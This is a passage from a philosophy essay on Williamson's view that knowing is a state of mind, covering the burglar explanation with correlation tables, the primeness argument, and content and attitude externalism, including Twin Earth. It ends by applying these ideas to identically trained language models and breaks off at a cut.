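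If the unconfident examinee knows the answer without believing it, every definition of knowledge as belief plus something else is wrong. This wouldn't refute the claim that knowing is a state of mind, because belief isn't part of Williamson's account of knowledge.

### Knowledge and action

In *Knowledge and its Limits*, Williamson supported his approach by comparing the relation between knowledge and belief to the relation between action and desire. An agent knows something when its belief fits the world because everything went well in forming the belief, and it acts when the world comes to fit its desire because everything went well in carrying out the desire. No philosopher of action would study wanting and trying while ignoring cases where people do things, and Williamson thought it equally perverse to study belief while ignoring knowledge.

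In his later retrospective, Williamson admits that the analogy never fully satisfied him. It ties action more closely to desire than to belief, although even in belief-desire psychology an agent needs both to decide. He concluded that he had conceded too much to that psychology by starting from belief and desire, so he started instead from knowledge and action. On his revised view, intention stands to action as belief stands to knowledge. If all goes well, Nadia reasons from her knowledge that the passport is in the drawer, and as a result she fetches it. If the passport has gone, she reasons from a mere belief, and if the drawer is jammed, her reasoning produces only an intention.

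Williamson now has to find a new place for desire. Miracchi and Carter, in *Refitting the Mirrors*, explain why he can't put it below intention, opposite an attitude weaker than belief, such as something merely appearing to someone to be so. Williamson thinks that belief is already at least as far from action as desire is, so a weaker attitude would be too far from action to be desire's counterpart. Since desires help supply what an agent reasons from, he moves them to the same side as belief, which gives him a further reason to treat them as beliefs about what would be good.

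One objection is that it can be rational to want incompatible things but not to believe them. Someone with two friends, Mary and John, who have applied for the same job can reasonably want each of them to get it. Williamson answers that the beliefs in question, that it would be good if Mary got the job and that it would be good if John got it, can both be true.

A stranger consequence is that desires can be defective in the same way as the beliefs in Gettier's examples. Suppose a sheep in a field full of iris, which poisons sheep, wants to eat a harmless plant that looks just like iris. On Williamson's view, the sheep has a true belief that the plant would be good to eat but doesn't know that it would be, so its *desire* is defective. The sheep's way of telling plants apart does seem faulty, but it is harder to find a fault in its wanting to eat this plant. A philosopher who finds none has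 a reason to keep desires and beliefs separate.

Miracchi and Carter accept that knowledge stands to belief as action stands to intention, but they deny that the two pairs mirror each other in direction of fit. In their view, the pairs share the relation between an achievement and an attempt at it. One reason is that other attitudes, such as understanding a subject as a whole, have the same structure but no obvious mirror image. Another is that a good action has to respond to how things are as well as change them, and they think it ethically important not to see action as simply bending the world to one's mind. They also point out that knowledge can be the result of reasoning as well as its starting point, which makes it doubtful that the contrast between inputs and outputs explains the analogy.

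Their proposal keeps the idea that we understand attempts through successes, which is what a knowledge-first philosopher most needs, and it doesn't require desires to be beliefs. But neither version of the analogy shows that the success is a state of mind. Williamson writes that knowing corresponds to doing and believing to trying. When Nadia opens a drawer, we would most readily call her trying mental, and the drawer's sliding open is not in her mind. Someone who takes the comparison seriously could likewise say that believing is the mental part of knowing and that the rest is outside the mind.

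### Is knowing a hybrid?

That thought leads to the main objection. On the *hybrid* view, knowing combines a mental part, the belief, with a non-mental part, the belief's being true and suitably connected with the facts. Williamson's first response is that the burden of proof lies with those who hold this view. People learn what a state of mind is from examples, and he thinks the examples naturally include factive attitudes. He says it would be strange if fearing were a state of mind and regretting were not, or if imagining were and remembering were not.

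However, the way people classify things is weak evidence here. Most people would call sunburn a condition of the skin. A burn from a lamp might leave the skin in exactly the same condition, but it would not be sunburn, because the sun didn't cause it. The everyday classification doesn't show that sunburn is a hybrid of a state of the skin and a fact about its history.

Another argument against Williamson is that people can tell what state of mind they are in, but can't always tell whether they know something. Just after the assassination of Lincoln, a well-informed citizen who hasn't heard the news still thinks he knows that Lincoln is President. He doesn't know this, and he can't discover his mistake by reflection. Williamson replies that the same is true of states that everyone counts as mental. A man may be convinced that he doesn't care who wins a match, until his disappointment reveals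 that he was hoping for a particular result. A member of a sect may think he believes that the world will end next year, and then notice that he is unwilling to cash in his pension. This reply succeeds, because if people always had to be able to tell whether they were in a mental state, hope and belief wouldn't count as mental either.

The hybrid view doesn't depend on that argument, though. Fricker (2009), in *Is knowing a state of mind?*, disputes the suggestion that anyone who accepts content externalism has no grounds for qualms about a further externalist claim. This is the claim that whether someone knows or merely believes can depend on her surroundings and still be a fact about her mind. Williamson concedes that content externalism doesn't entail this further claim. But he argues that people usually reject it because they hold a general conviction that the mind is internal, and that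 anyone who accepts content externalism has already given up that conviction.

But a difference between the two could justify accepting only the first. *Knowledge as a (non-factive) mental state* describes the second as unusually severe, because it implies that a person's state of mind could change rapidly through events with which she has no causal contact. If Nadia is at work when her husband moves the passport, she immediately stops knowing where it is, although what she is thinking about stays the same.

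Williamson replies in *Knowledge First* that involving the world is the point of such states and doesn't make them impure. His example is loving Heloise, which nobody can do without a suitable relation to her. He thinks it would be a mistake to look for a purely inner core of that state that someone could have even if she had never existed. The example works well for content but is less helpful for knowledge, because a man who loves Heloise goes on loving her after she dies, whether or not he has heard the news, while Nadia stops knowing where her passport is once someone moves it.

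In a well-known case, a man driving through the countryside looks at a barn and believes that it is a barn. He doesn't realize that all the other "barns" in the area are painted fronts, any of which would have fooled him. Many philosophers say that he doesn't know he is looking at a barn, because he is right by luck. Li (2021), in *Accidentally True Beliefs and the Williamsonian Mental State of Knowing*, uses the case to test whether knowing and having an accidentally true belief are different states of mind. If the man doesn't know, then on Williamson's account he doesn't even see that it is a barn, and painted fronts he has never seen make a difference to his state of mind. Williamson's defenders can accept this or say that the man does know, which many people find just as natural.

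In *Belief and Knowledge*, a summary of part of his book *Explaining Our Actions* (2025), Peter Carruthers objects that scientists who study vision and memory have no use for a factive state of seeing or remembering. They study the processes that produce visual states and memories, whether or not the results are correct. He adds that almost all cognitive science treats the mind as working with representations, which have conditions under which they are correct. Whether those conditions are met can vary while the representation stays the same, so this approach does not allow for a state of mind that is correct by definition.

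*Knowledge First*, published a decade earlier, contains material for a reply. Williamson argues there that misperceiving is a departure from perceiving, and that the states in which someone perceives or seems to perceive have only their relation to the successful case in common. Carruthers could grant much of this. Biologists understand a failing heart through what hearts are for, but they don't conclude that a heart that pumps well is a different kind of organ.

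Carruthers's point about usefulness is more open to challenge. A scientist who wants to explain how the visual system detects an edge may well not need to mention knowledge. It doesn't follow that we can leave knowledge out when we explain why Nadia came back downstairs with her passport, or why a person keeps looking for something all afternoon.

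## Whether knowledge predicts action better than belief does

A burglar spends a whole night ransacking a house, though every extra hour makes it more likely that someone will catch him. In *Knowledge and its Limits*, Williamson says the burglar stays so long because he knew, when he entered the house, that there was a diamond in it. Williamson thinks it would be a worse explanation to say only that the burglar believed this and was right.

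His reason is that the burglar may discover a mistake during the night. Suppose the burglar thinks there is a diamond in the house only because someone told him there was one under the bed, when in fact the only diamond is in a drawer. His belief that there is a diamond in the house is true, but it rests on a false one. When he looks under the bed and finds nothing, he will probably decide that his informant was wrong and go home. If he had known that there was a diamond in the house, his belief would not have rested on a falsehood, and he would have had no such mistake to discover. The belief is true in both cases, so truth alone can't account for the difference.

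Imagine 200 burglars, half of whom have a true belief that there is a diamond in the house they are entering.

| State on entering | Burglars | Chance of staying all night | Number who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows there is a diamond | 80 | 0.9 | 72 |
| Believes it truly, but from a falsehood | 20 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Has no true belief that there is one | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |

If you learn that a burglar knows about the diamond, the chance that he stays is 0.9. If you learn only that he has a true belief about it, the chance is 0.78, since 78 of the 100 true believers stay. The gap is fairly small because most of the true believers also know about the diamond. Among those who don't, the chance is only 0.3.

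### Accuracy, generality and correlation

Williamson judges explanations partly by how strongly the state correlates with the action, though he thinks other qualities also make an explanation good. In *Extended minds and prime mental conditions*, Drayson distinguishes two things that contribute to this correlation. An explanation is *accurate* if the action is likely given the state, and *general* if the action seldom happens without the state. If a man has food poisoning, "his chicken was undercooked" is a better explanation than "it was something he ate", which is not very accurate because most meals do no harm. It is also better than naming the exact recipe of the chicken dish, which is not general enough because undercooked chicken would have made him ill whatever the recipe.

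In the table, knowledge is the more accurate explanation (0.9 against 0.78), but true belief is slightly more general. Of the burglars without knowledge, 16 in 120 stay anyway, or about 0.13; of those without a true belief, 10 in 100 do. The correlation coefficient combines the two considerations. For a state S and an action A it is

r = [P(A given S) − P(A given not-S)] × √[P(S) × P(not-S) ÷ (P(A) × P(not-A))]

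and it is 0 if the state makes no difference to the action and 1 if they always go together. Here it comes to about 0.76 for knowledge and 0.68 for true belief, so knowledge does better.

Knowledge would not be the better predictor with every set of numbers. If the burglars who relied on a falsehood had a 0.6 chance of staying instead of 0.3, knowledge would still be the more accurate explanation, but its correlation with staying would be 0.70, against 0.74 for true belief. This is consistent with Williamson's condition that knowledge correlates better if the chance of the action rises much more between true belief without knowledge and knowledge than between no true belief and true belief without knowledge. Those increases are 0.6 and 0.2 in the original table, and 0.3 and 0.5 in the altered one.

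### The factoring objection

Many philosophers think that no such correlation could show that knowledge plays any causal role. When the burglar pulls open a drawer, signals from his brain move his arm, and a diamond he hasn't found yet can't affect those signals. *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation* (Magnus and Cohen 2003) quotes Colin McGinn, who thinks that minds are like billiard balls in that their effects depend on properties they have where the causing happens.

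According to the *factoring objection*, any state that depends on a person's surroundings can be split into an inner part, which causes behaviour, and an outer part, which doesn't. For knowledge, the inner part is belief, as on the hybrid view. A person's perfect physical duplicate would share the inner part and move in the same way. The philosopher Stephen Stich concluded that "what knowledge adds to belief is psychologically irrelevant".

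The objection also applies to belief if what a belief is about depends on the believer's surroundings. Defenders of the objection usually respond by splitting belief too, into something in the head and a fact about what that thing represents. Some of them call the part in the head *narrow content*.

Williamson traces the objection to a fear of "magical action at a distance", and points out that we normally describe the behaviour we explain in external terms as well. We ask why a woman flipped a wasp out of the window, or why Napoleon invaded Russia, and a list of muscle contractions would not answer either question. He is right about what people ask, but this doesn't defeat the objection, because its defenders can split the behaviour too, into Napoleon's movements and the fact that they led to an invasion of Russia.

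### Two informants

Williamson's more ambitious reply is that knowledge has no inner and outer parts of the kind the objection requires. *Prime Cuts and the Method of Recombination* (Ruben, 2020) sets out the definitions he needs to state it. A *case* is a complete way for things to be, for a particular person at a particular time. A *condition*, such as being happy, either holds or doesn't in each case. Inner conditions depend only on what is inside the person, and outer conditions only on what is outside. A condition is *composite* if it amounts to an inner condition and an outer condition both holding, and *prime* if it doesn't.

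The argument that knowing is prime goes as follows.

1. Suppose that knowing something is composite, and consists of an inner condition N and an outer condition E.
2. Take two cases in which a person knows it. N and E obtain in both.
3. Now take a third case, exactly like the first on the inside and exactly like the second on the outside. N obtains because it did in the first case, and E obtains because it did in the second.
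4. So the person must know it in the third case too. If she doesn't, knowing is not composite.

To find such a third case, Williamson imagines two informants, Smith and Brown, who both tell a woman that an election was rigged. They are right, and she has no other evidence. One informant is honest and the other is not, and she trusts only one of them.

| Case | Honest informant | Whom she trusts | Does she know? |
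|---|---|---|---|
| First | Smith | Smith | Yes |
| Second | Brown | Brown | Yes |
| Third | Brown | Smith | No |

In the third case, her internal state is the same as in the first, and her surroundings are the same as in the second. But she has believed the dishonest informant, so she doesn't know. Knowing that somebody rigged the election is therefore prime.

Ruben objects that the argument confuses specific conditions, such as trusting Smith, with general ones, such as trusting somebody. He argues that philosophers who analyse knowledge want general conditions, and that once we leave out Smith and Brown there is nothing to recombine. But Williamson recombines whole cases, not the conditions that make up a proposed analysis. The lecture notes *Williamson's proof of the primeness of mental states* show that he can say what the inner and outer halves would have to be before anyone offers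 a particular account of them. Any inner condition that obtains in the first case, whether general or specific, also obtains in the third.

A more damaging objection, which Ruben credits to Anthony Brueckner and Hannes Leitgeb, is that hardly anyone thought the two parts were independent. On a sensible account of learning from others, the person she trusts must be the *same* person who is honest, and her belief must come from what that person told her. The third case breaks this link. The same thing happens with keys and locks. If two keys fit two different locks, the first key won't turn in the second lock, so fitting is prime by Williamson's test. But we can still explain why a door opened by describing the key, the lock and how their shapes match.

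Williamson argues that belief is also prime, and Magnus and Cohen make the same complaint there. On the kind of theory they have in mind, someone believes that tigers growl if a representation in her head plays the right role in her thinking and that same representation means that tigers growl. The inner part (its role) and the outer part (its meaning) concern the same representation, so we can't vary them independently. On this theory, belief can therefore be prime while something in the head still causes behaviour. Magnus and Cohen report that Williamson accepts that his argument doesn't work against parts linked in this way, but he doubts that the inner parts would explain people's actions well enough.

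Someone who wants to keep inner and outer parts could also replace "he knew there was a diamond" with a complete physical description of the burglar and his surroundings, which would entail that he knew. Williamson replies that this description would include many irrelevant details. Drayson's examples are the neurons that control the burglar's eye movements and the way the diamond bends light. He would still have searched all night if these had been different, so the explanation isn't general enough. That seems right, but an opponent can instead look for a state that leaves out the irrelevant details and still isn't knowledge.

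### Beliefs that will survive scrutiny

Magnus and Cohen propose such a state. They begin with another of Williamson's examples, in which a man is about to knock on your door and you are tempted not to answer. Williamson says that you can better predict whether he will take offence by asking whether he *knows* you are in than by asking whether he believes it. If he knows, your silence probably won't change his mind, and he will be annoyed. If he merely has a true belief, he may decide that you are out.

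In their analysis, the man's annoyance depends directly on what he believes after knocking. If he still believes you are in, he will be just as cross whether or not he knows it. Knowledge helps predict his annoyance only because it makes him more likely to keep his belief. Your silence should discourage him equally in either case, provided he is equally confident, but it may also make him reconsider his reasons. He may then notice that he inferred you were in from something false, whereas if he knew, his reasons will withstand the scrutiny.

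Magnus and Cohen therefore suggest that we compare knowledge with *true belief that will survive scrutiny*. Such belief predicts the man's annoyance in this example just as well as knowledge does, and we can specify it without mentioning knowledge. It may predict better than knowledge, because he could know that you are in and then forget, or wrongly talk himself out of believing it. They don't rely on this advantage, since Williamson could switch to knowledge that will survive scrutiny.

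They also consider the objection that an action should not be explained by what will happen to a belief later. They answer that the belief survives scrutiny before the man becomes angry, and that whatever makes it durable is already present when he knocks. This is convincing, as long as someone can say what those features are. Otherwise, saying that he kept looking because he had the kind of belief that keeps people looking explains very little.

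In *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors* (2021), Logins defends Williamson with a dilemma about beliefs that will survive scrutiny. If such a belief is just a stubborn one, it won't explain most of the cases, because most people who know things are not stubborn about them. If instead it is safe from whatever further inquiry might turn up, Logins suspects that it is simply knowledge.

The first half of the dilemma is sound, and Williamson had already made the point. A stubborn burglar would ransack the house all night whether or not he knew there was a diamond in it. Suppose 10 of the 200 burglars are like this, and all of them stay. Stubbornness is then a perfectly accurate explanation of their staying, because a stubborn burglar's chance of staying is 1. But 78 of the 88 burglars who stay are not stubborn, and the correlation between stubbornness and staying is only about 0.26, so stubbornness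 explains almost nothing about the other burglars. The stubborn burglars also show that knowledge isn't necessary for persistence, and if one of them happens to know about the diamond, his knowledge may have little to do with his staying.

The second half is weaker, because a belief can fall short of knowledge even if nothing the burglar finds tonight would undermine it. Suppose he thinks there is a diamond in the house only because he has heard that the owner inherited one from her mother. The mother sold hers years ago, but the owner has since bought another. This is a Gettier case, so he doesn't know that there is a diamond in the house. But nothing he finds in the drawers will reveal his mistake, so he will search for as long as a burglar who knows.

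Williamson admits that he can't prove that knowledge is indispensable, since infinitely many substitutes could be proposed. Instead, he offers a recipe for challenging any given substitute, which is to find a case where someone has one of the substitute and knowledge without the other, then adjust the story until the difference affects what the person does. The recipe works against true belief but not against a belief that will survive tonight's search, because that substitute is tailored to the action we want to explain.

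Williamson also describes a celebrity who has committed a murder and hunts down the witnesses who know she did it, because those who merely believe it won't hold up under cross-examination. Magnus and Cohen reply that a witness who is persistent enough to convince a jury is dangerous to her whether or not he knows. That is true, but his belief has to withstand cross-examination, while the visitor's has to withstand silence from the house and the burglar's has to withstand finding nothing under the bed. Tailoring a substitute for knowledge to each story therefore requires a new state each time, whereas knowledge covers all three, if imperfectly.

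### Belief during the search

Kipper (2018), in *Acting on true belief*, argues that a better explanation of the burglar's behaviour mentions only his beliefs. According to Logins's account of the argument, the burglar enters the house believing that it contains a diamond and goes on believing this all night. This *continuous belief* correlates more strongly with his searching all night than his initial knowledge does. It also correlates more strongly than continuous knowledge does, because a burglar who loses his knowledge but keeps his belief will go on searching.

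Logins replies that Williamson asked which features of the situation *when the burglar entered* led him to stay. A state that lasts as long as the action may accompany it without causing it. If Logins walks around his office all afternoon while digesting his lunch, the two correlate very closely, but the digestion doesn't make him walk. He adds that Kipper's reasoning would also rule out explanations by initial beliefs, desires and intentions, since a state that lasts throughout the action will always correlate with it better than one the person had beforehand.

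The second point is good, but the comparison with digestion isn't. The burglar's belief at midnight that there is a diamond plausibly causes him to open another drawer a minute later, and he would leave if he stopped believing it. But that belief doesn't explain why he was still convinced at midnight, after hours of finding nothing. To explain that, we have to go back to the state he was in when he arrived. Kipper himself allows that Williamson's explanation is better if we consider only facts from before the action.

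Logins suggests why the initial state matters. He imagines many burglars who know that there is a diamond in the house, and matches each with one who merely has a true belief. All of them come across modest evidence against it, such as an empty safe. Most of those who know will go on believing, and more of the others will give up the belief. Knowledge, he suggests, is more *resilient* than true belief. This fits well with Magnus and Cohen's analysis. Both sides can say that the burglar's knowledge on entering sustains his belief and that the belief keeps him searching. His knowledge is still a cause of his searching, even though it works through his belief. But if we already knew that he would keep his belief until dawn, we would learn nothing more about whether he would stay from being told that he also knew the diamond was there.

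### When the diamond has gone

A false belief can be resilient too. Bernard Molyneux, whose argument Logins discusses, supposes that somebody removes the diamond just before the burglar arrives. The burglar no longer knows that there is a diamond in the house, but he still searches all night. The blog post *reply to holmen on williamson* (2009) describes a case in which a wildly improbable quantum event makes the burglar's belief false but leaves his conviction unchanged, and concludes that he would behave the same way. If anything, a burglar in this position might search for longer, because there is no diamond to find.

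Logins answers that knowledge can explain the original burglar's persistence without explaining everyone's. An opponent would have to identify an inner state that is present when people persist and absent when they give up. But having good grounds that the search won't undermine is a fairly obvious candidate. Suppose that 20 of the 100 burglars without a true belief are in Molyneux's situation and each have a 0.9 chance of staying, while the other 80 still each have a 0.1 chance. The correlation between knowledge and staying drops to about 0.62, while the correlation between belief on good grounds, true or false, and staying is about 0.76.

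Whether a belief is true can still make some difference to whether a person keeps acting on it. A burglar looking for a diamond that is no longer in the house may find an open jewel case, or signs that the owner packed in a hurry, and go home. People are generally more likely to discover evidence against a false belief than a true one, and the longer an action takes, the more chances they have to discover it.

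Whether someone knows something or merely believes it hardly matters for a single movement. When the burglar reaches for the first drawer, he has had no time to discover anything, and he would reach for it in the same way if his belief were false or badly founded. *The internal and external components of cognition* argues that some of the causal processes involved in thinking are entirely internal, and that Williamson's arguments leave this possibility open. So belief still has a role in explaining the single movement, as it did when Nadia opened her drawer.

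Knowledge predicts action better than belief does over longer periods. Someone watching the burglar climb through the window doesn't know whether he will look under the bed first or find the safe empty, so she can't easily tell whether his belief will last the night. But she may well be able to tell that he knows the diamond is there, perhaps because she saw him watching the owner put it away, and she could then reasonably expect a long search. (The same question arises about software agents that keep searching after their first attempts fail.) Knowledge is therefore a useful guide to what people will do. But this doesn't establish Williamson's claim that we can't replace it without loss, because the observer would predict as well or better if she knew the burglar's grounds in detail.

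Logins also has an argument that doesn't depend on actions. He thinks that knowledge is often the best explanation of emotions such as taking offence. Following the philosopher Robert Gordon, he notes that a man can't normally be angry *that you are ignoring him* unless you are. Gordon thought that such emotions require knowledge, while hope and fear exclude it. However, a visitor who wrongly thinks you are at home may feel the same fury and kick the door just as hard. We would say he is angry because he *thinks* you are ignoring him. So part of the connection between knowledge and the emotion comes from how we describe the emotion.

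Descriptions matter in the same way when we explain successes. Pavese (2021) observes that belief-centred psychology has traditionally explained only what people attempt, and she proposes a knowledge-centred psychology to explain what they succeed in doing. Logins likewise suggests that finding the diamond would be a better test case than ransacking the house. Truth is certainly needed here, as it was when Nadia fetched her passport. But the burglar who has heard about the mother's diamond searches just as long and can find the one the owner bought.

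## Whether states of mind depend on surroundings

Nadia can say what she is thinking about without leaving her chair, but she has to go and look to find out whether her passport is in the drawer. It is natural to infer that what she thinks depends only on what is inside her. *Content internalism* is the precise version of this claim, that if two subjects are exactly alike on the inside, their attitudes have the same contents.

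Besides this special access to our own thoughts, content internalism has a causal motive, which also underlies the factoring objection. A diamond the burglar hasn't found can't cause his arm to move. Williamson observes that content internalists who call themselves naturalists tend to worry about causes, while those who call themselves anti-naturalists tend to worry about access.

### Twin Earth

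In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is like Earth except that the liquid in its seas and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. XYZ looks and tastes the same as H₂O, and the people there call it "water". In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the liquids apart. Oscar, on Earth, and his double on Twin Earth might have had the same feelings and the same inner monologue. Yet Putnam held that Oscar's word "water" referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ.

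His reason was that someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means that anything else is water if it is the same liquid as the one in the glass. Finding out what makes two samples the same liquid may take a great deal of science. An English speaker in 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" would therefore have been mistaken, even though nobody could have corrected him for another fifty years.

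A well-known flaw in the example is that human bodies consist largely of water, so Oscar's double can't be an exact duplicate. Putnam's other examples avoid this. In one, aluminium and molybdenum have swapped names on Twin Earth, and most people on either planet can't tell pans made of the two metals apart. In another, which needs no science fiction, Putnam said that his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers could identify them. He called this the *division of linguistic labour*.

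At this stage Putnam was making a point about words, and he described Oscar and his double as being in the same psychological state. Tyler Burge extended the point to thoughts in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979). In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in *Narrow Mental Content*, a man thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. Now suppose he had grown up with the same internal history in a community where people used "arthritis" for rheumatoid ailments in general. His belief could then have been true. The belief he actually has could not be true, so the two beliefs must differ in content, although nothing inside him is different. Burge gave similar examples about sofas and contracts, so the argument isn't confined to substances with a hidden chemistry. Putnam came to accept Burge's conclusion.

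Gabriel Segal thinks that neither Putnam nor Burge has shown that any content depends on surroundings. He replies that a man who believes arthritis can occur in the thigh lacks the concept of arthritis and has a concept of his own, for which English has no word. But when the doctor explains the mistake, the man will probably say that he was wrong about arthritis, not that he had been thinking about something else. Segal's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that people once reasoned about phlogiston and witches, and their beliefs explained what they did, though their surroundings contained neither. This shows that a concept can guide someone's reasoning without having a referent, but not that a referent makes no difference to content when there is one.

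If Burge is right, the argument from access must contain a mistake. Williamson answers that someone who thinks about his own belief reuses the concept in that belief. When Oscar thinks "I believe that water is wet", his word "water" refers to whatever it refers to in the belief, so he can't misidentify the liquid. He couldn't tell H₂O from XYZ, but he doesn't need to in order to know what he thinks.

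Michael McKinsey's "Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access" (1991) raises a puzzle for externalism. If Oscar can know by reflection that he is thinking about water, and by philosophical argument that nobody could do so without some contact with water, then he can apparently work out, without observation, that water exists. Most externalists deny that philosophical argument establishes a requirement that strong. A chemist in a world without water could perhaps have a theory of H₂O, and so think about water without any contact with it. Nor can anyone tell by reflection alone whether "water", like "phlogiston", refers to nothing.

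### Narrow content

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) criticised the assumption that no genuine psychological state requires the existence of anything besides the subject, which he called *methodological solipsism*. Jerry Fodor adopted it as a policy in "Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology" (1980). He held that thinking is computation over mental representations (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*). A computation responds to a symbol's form, not to what the symbol stands for, so Fodor concluded that psychologists studying mental processes should ignore truth and reference. One of his examples was an early program by Terry Winograd that reported on the blocks it was moving when there were no blocks. Fodor compared this to a computer dreaming that it was a robot.

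Drayson points out that this kind of internalism is a rule about how to do psychology, and that someone could accept it because of how psychologists work, without any view about what minds are made of.

Fodor didn't want to give up explaining behaviour by content. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he argued as follows.

1. Mental states cause behaviour in virtue of their contents.
2. What a thing can cause depends only on its intrinsic features, the ones that any exact duplicate would share.
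3. Broad content, the kind that differs between Oscar and his double, doesn't depend only on intrinsic features.
4. So mental states must also have a *narrow content*, which duplicates share.

Burge rejected the second premise. He pointed out that we usually identify causal powers relative to normal surroundings. Even if a surgeon could replace a heart with an organ whose function was to pump waste, we would still have good reason to distinguish the two organs. Fodor later accepted that some relations to surroundings affect what a thing can cause. Being a planet does, for example, but being in a universe where a certain coin landed heads does not. This leaves open whether Oscar's relation to water is more like the first case or the second.

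Williamson objects that nobody has explained what narrow content is, and he calls narrow contents "promissory notes which have never been redeemed". Oscar and his double share all their narrow contents because they are duplicates, but no two actual people are duplicates. Nadia and her husband both believe that there are tigers, though their brains differ in countless ways. An account of narrow content would have to say what it takes for them to share the narrow content of this belief, or for Nadia to keep it for five minutes while her brain is changing. We understand how broad contents work because we attribute them to one another all the time.

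The best answer is Fodor's proposal that the narrow content of a thought is a function from contexts to broad contents. Oscar's thought "water is wet" is about H₂O if he lives on Earth and about XYZ if he lives on Twin Earth, and the same is true of his double's thought. Two people can share this function without being duplicates, just as two pocket calculators with different circuits can both compute square roots.

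But to work out what Nadia's thought would be about on Twin Earth, we have to decide what stays the same about her when we imagine her there. If only the sound of the word "water" stays the same, the word could have meant anything. If everything inside her stays the same, the function applies only to her duplicates, and Williamson's question arises again.

David Chalmers gives a more careful version in "The Components of Content" (2002). He asks what a thinker with unlimited powers of reasoning would conclude about each way the world might turn out to be. Nadia would conclude that water is XYZ if she were told that the clear liquid in the rivers and taps around her is XYZ, and that water is H₂O if she were told that the liquid is H₂O. The narrow content of her thought is the whole pattern of these conclusions, and her husband shares it if he would draw the same ones.

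This gives a condition for sharing a narrow content, so Williamson's complaint is too strong if he means that internalists have no account at all. But people may hardly ever meet the condition. Suppose the liquid in the rivers turned out to be XYZ and the liquid in the taps H₂O. Nadia might conclude that water is the liquid in the taps, and her husband that it is the liquid in the rivers. If so, they would not share the narrow content of any belief about water, though in ordinary terms they agree that it is wet. Chalmers can say that similar narrow contents are enough to explain behaviour, and perhaps they are, but someone would then have to say how similar they must be. Fodor himself decided in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) that psychology could do without narrow content.

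### Content and attitude

In Putnam's and Burge's cases, the attitude stays the same and the content changes. Oscar and his double both believe something, but they believe different things. Attitude externalism relies on cases where the content stays the same and the attitude changes. Nadia has the same thought about her passport whether it is in the drawer or the suitcase, but she knows in one case and merely believes in the other. There are therefore four possible combinations.

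| | Internalism about attitude | Externalism about attitude |
|---|---|---|
| **Internalism about content** | Fodor in the 1980s, Stich, Segal | No well-known defender |
| **Externalism about content** | Burge, Fricker | Williamson, McDowell |

The labels are approximate. Fodor accepted that ordinary contents are broad and was an internalist only about the contents that explain behaviour. John McDowell defended a form of content externalism on which someone who hallucinates a wasp and thinks "this wasp is alive" has no complete thought. He also held that seeing that something is so differs in kind from merely seeming to see it.

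The table shows why content externalism doesn't imply that knowing is a state of mind. Burge could be right about arthritis even if the hybrid view is right about knowing. If both are right, the mental part of knowing would be a belief with broad content.

It is also consistent to be an externalist about attitude but not about content. Consider a student who believes that there are infinitely many primes because her teacher told her so. The content of her belief may not depend on her surroundings, since mathematics has no counterpart of XYZ, but whether she knows that there are infinitely many primes could still depend on whether her teacher knew it.

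Williamson accepts that both mixed positions are consistent but thinks neither is naturally motivated. Both conflict with the general conviction that the mind is internal, and he thinks anyone who gives up that conviction should prefer a unified picture. He calls content externalism the first wave of a revolution and attitude externalism the second, and says that many leaders of the first wave found the second "an externalism too far".

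However, Burge's position has a motivation that doesn't rely on the idea that the mind is internal. A scientist who studies vision may have to look at an animal's surroundings to find out what a visual state represents. Once she knows, she can study the state without asking whether it is correct on a given occasion, which was Carruthers's point. This is a reason to be an externalist about content but not about attitude.

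The difference in speed noted earlier is a weaker reason. Nadia's knowledge can vanish in a moment while what she is thinking about stays the same, but the contents of her thoughts can change quickly too. If someone swapped the wasp on the window for another while she blinked, her next thought, "this wasp is alive", would be about the new wasp. She would be looking at the new wasp, though, whereas she has no contact with the passport when her husband moves it.

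### One file of weights in three worlds

Unlike the imaginary human duplicates, software duplicates are easy to make. If engineers train the same program twice on the same text, with the same random choices, they should get the same weights. We can therefore apply the table to a language model without the complication that human bodies contain water.

Suppose that people in three worlds have written exactly the same text, including many reports of "water" under dry riverbeds. In the *H₂O world*, people have dug there and found H₂O. In the *XYZ world*, people have dug there and found XYZ. In the *forged world*, "water" refers to H₂O, but nobody has dug. One forger wrote all the reports, and the ground under the riverbeds is dry. Engineers in each world train a model on this text and end up with the same weights. If these models have beliefs, are they all in the same state of mind?

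| Position | H₂O world and XYZ world | H₂O world and forged world |
|---|---|---|
| Internalism about both | Same | Same |
| Externalism about content only | Different | Same |
| Externalism about attitude only | Same | Different |
| Externalism about both | Different | Different |

If the first position is right, an engineer who fully understood a model's weights and what happens when it runs could in principle discover everything it thinks. If the second is right, she would also need to know what the words in the training text referred to. The models in the H₂O world and the forged world would have the same belief, but it would be true in the H₂O world and false in the forged one. If externalism about attitude is also right, she would need to know how the people who wrote the text found things out, because the model in the H₂O world might know something about riverbeds that the model in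 the forged world merely believes. An internalist about attitude could agree that only the model in the H₂O world knows it, but would deny that this is a difference in the models' states of mind.

None of this affects which words the model produces. Given the same prompt and the same random choices, it gives the same answer in all three worlds, as Fodor's solipsism would lead us to expect. But if the model directs a drill, the drill strikes H₂O in one world, XYZ in another and nothing in the third.

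Copying raises a question that Oscar's case leaves in the background. Suppose that someone carries the file from the H₂O world to the XYZ world and people there start using it. If the content of the model's states depends on the text that produced them, they are still about H₂O. If it depends on the people who now talk to the model, they are about XYZ. Content externalism says that surroundings matter but doesn't say *which* surroundings, and for a file that people can copy anywhere in seconds this makes a practical difference. (A frozen file can also stay in one place while the facts change around it.)

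### Can text connect a system to the world?

The discussion so far has assumed that a model trained on text can have thoughts about water, which many people doubt. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this doubt in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020) with a hyperintelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. The octopus learns to imitate the islanders' messages, but when one of them describes a newly invented catapult, the octopus has never encountered anything outside the sea from which it could learn what the words refer to.

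In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) check whether language models meet the conditions that the main theories set for an internal state to represent something. They examine a model's *activations*, the patterns of numbers inside it as it processes a text, rather than its output.

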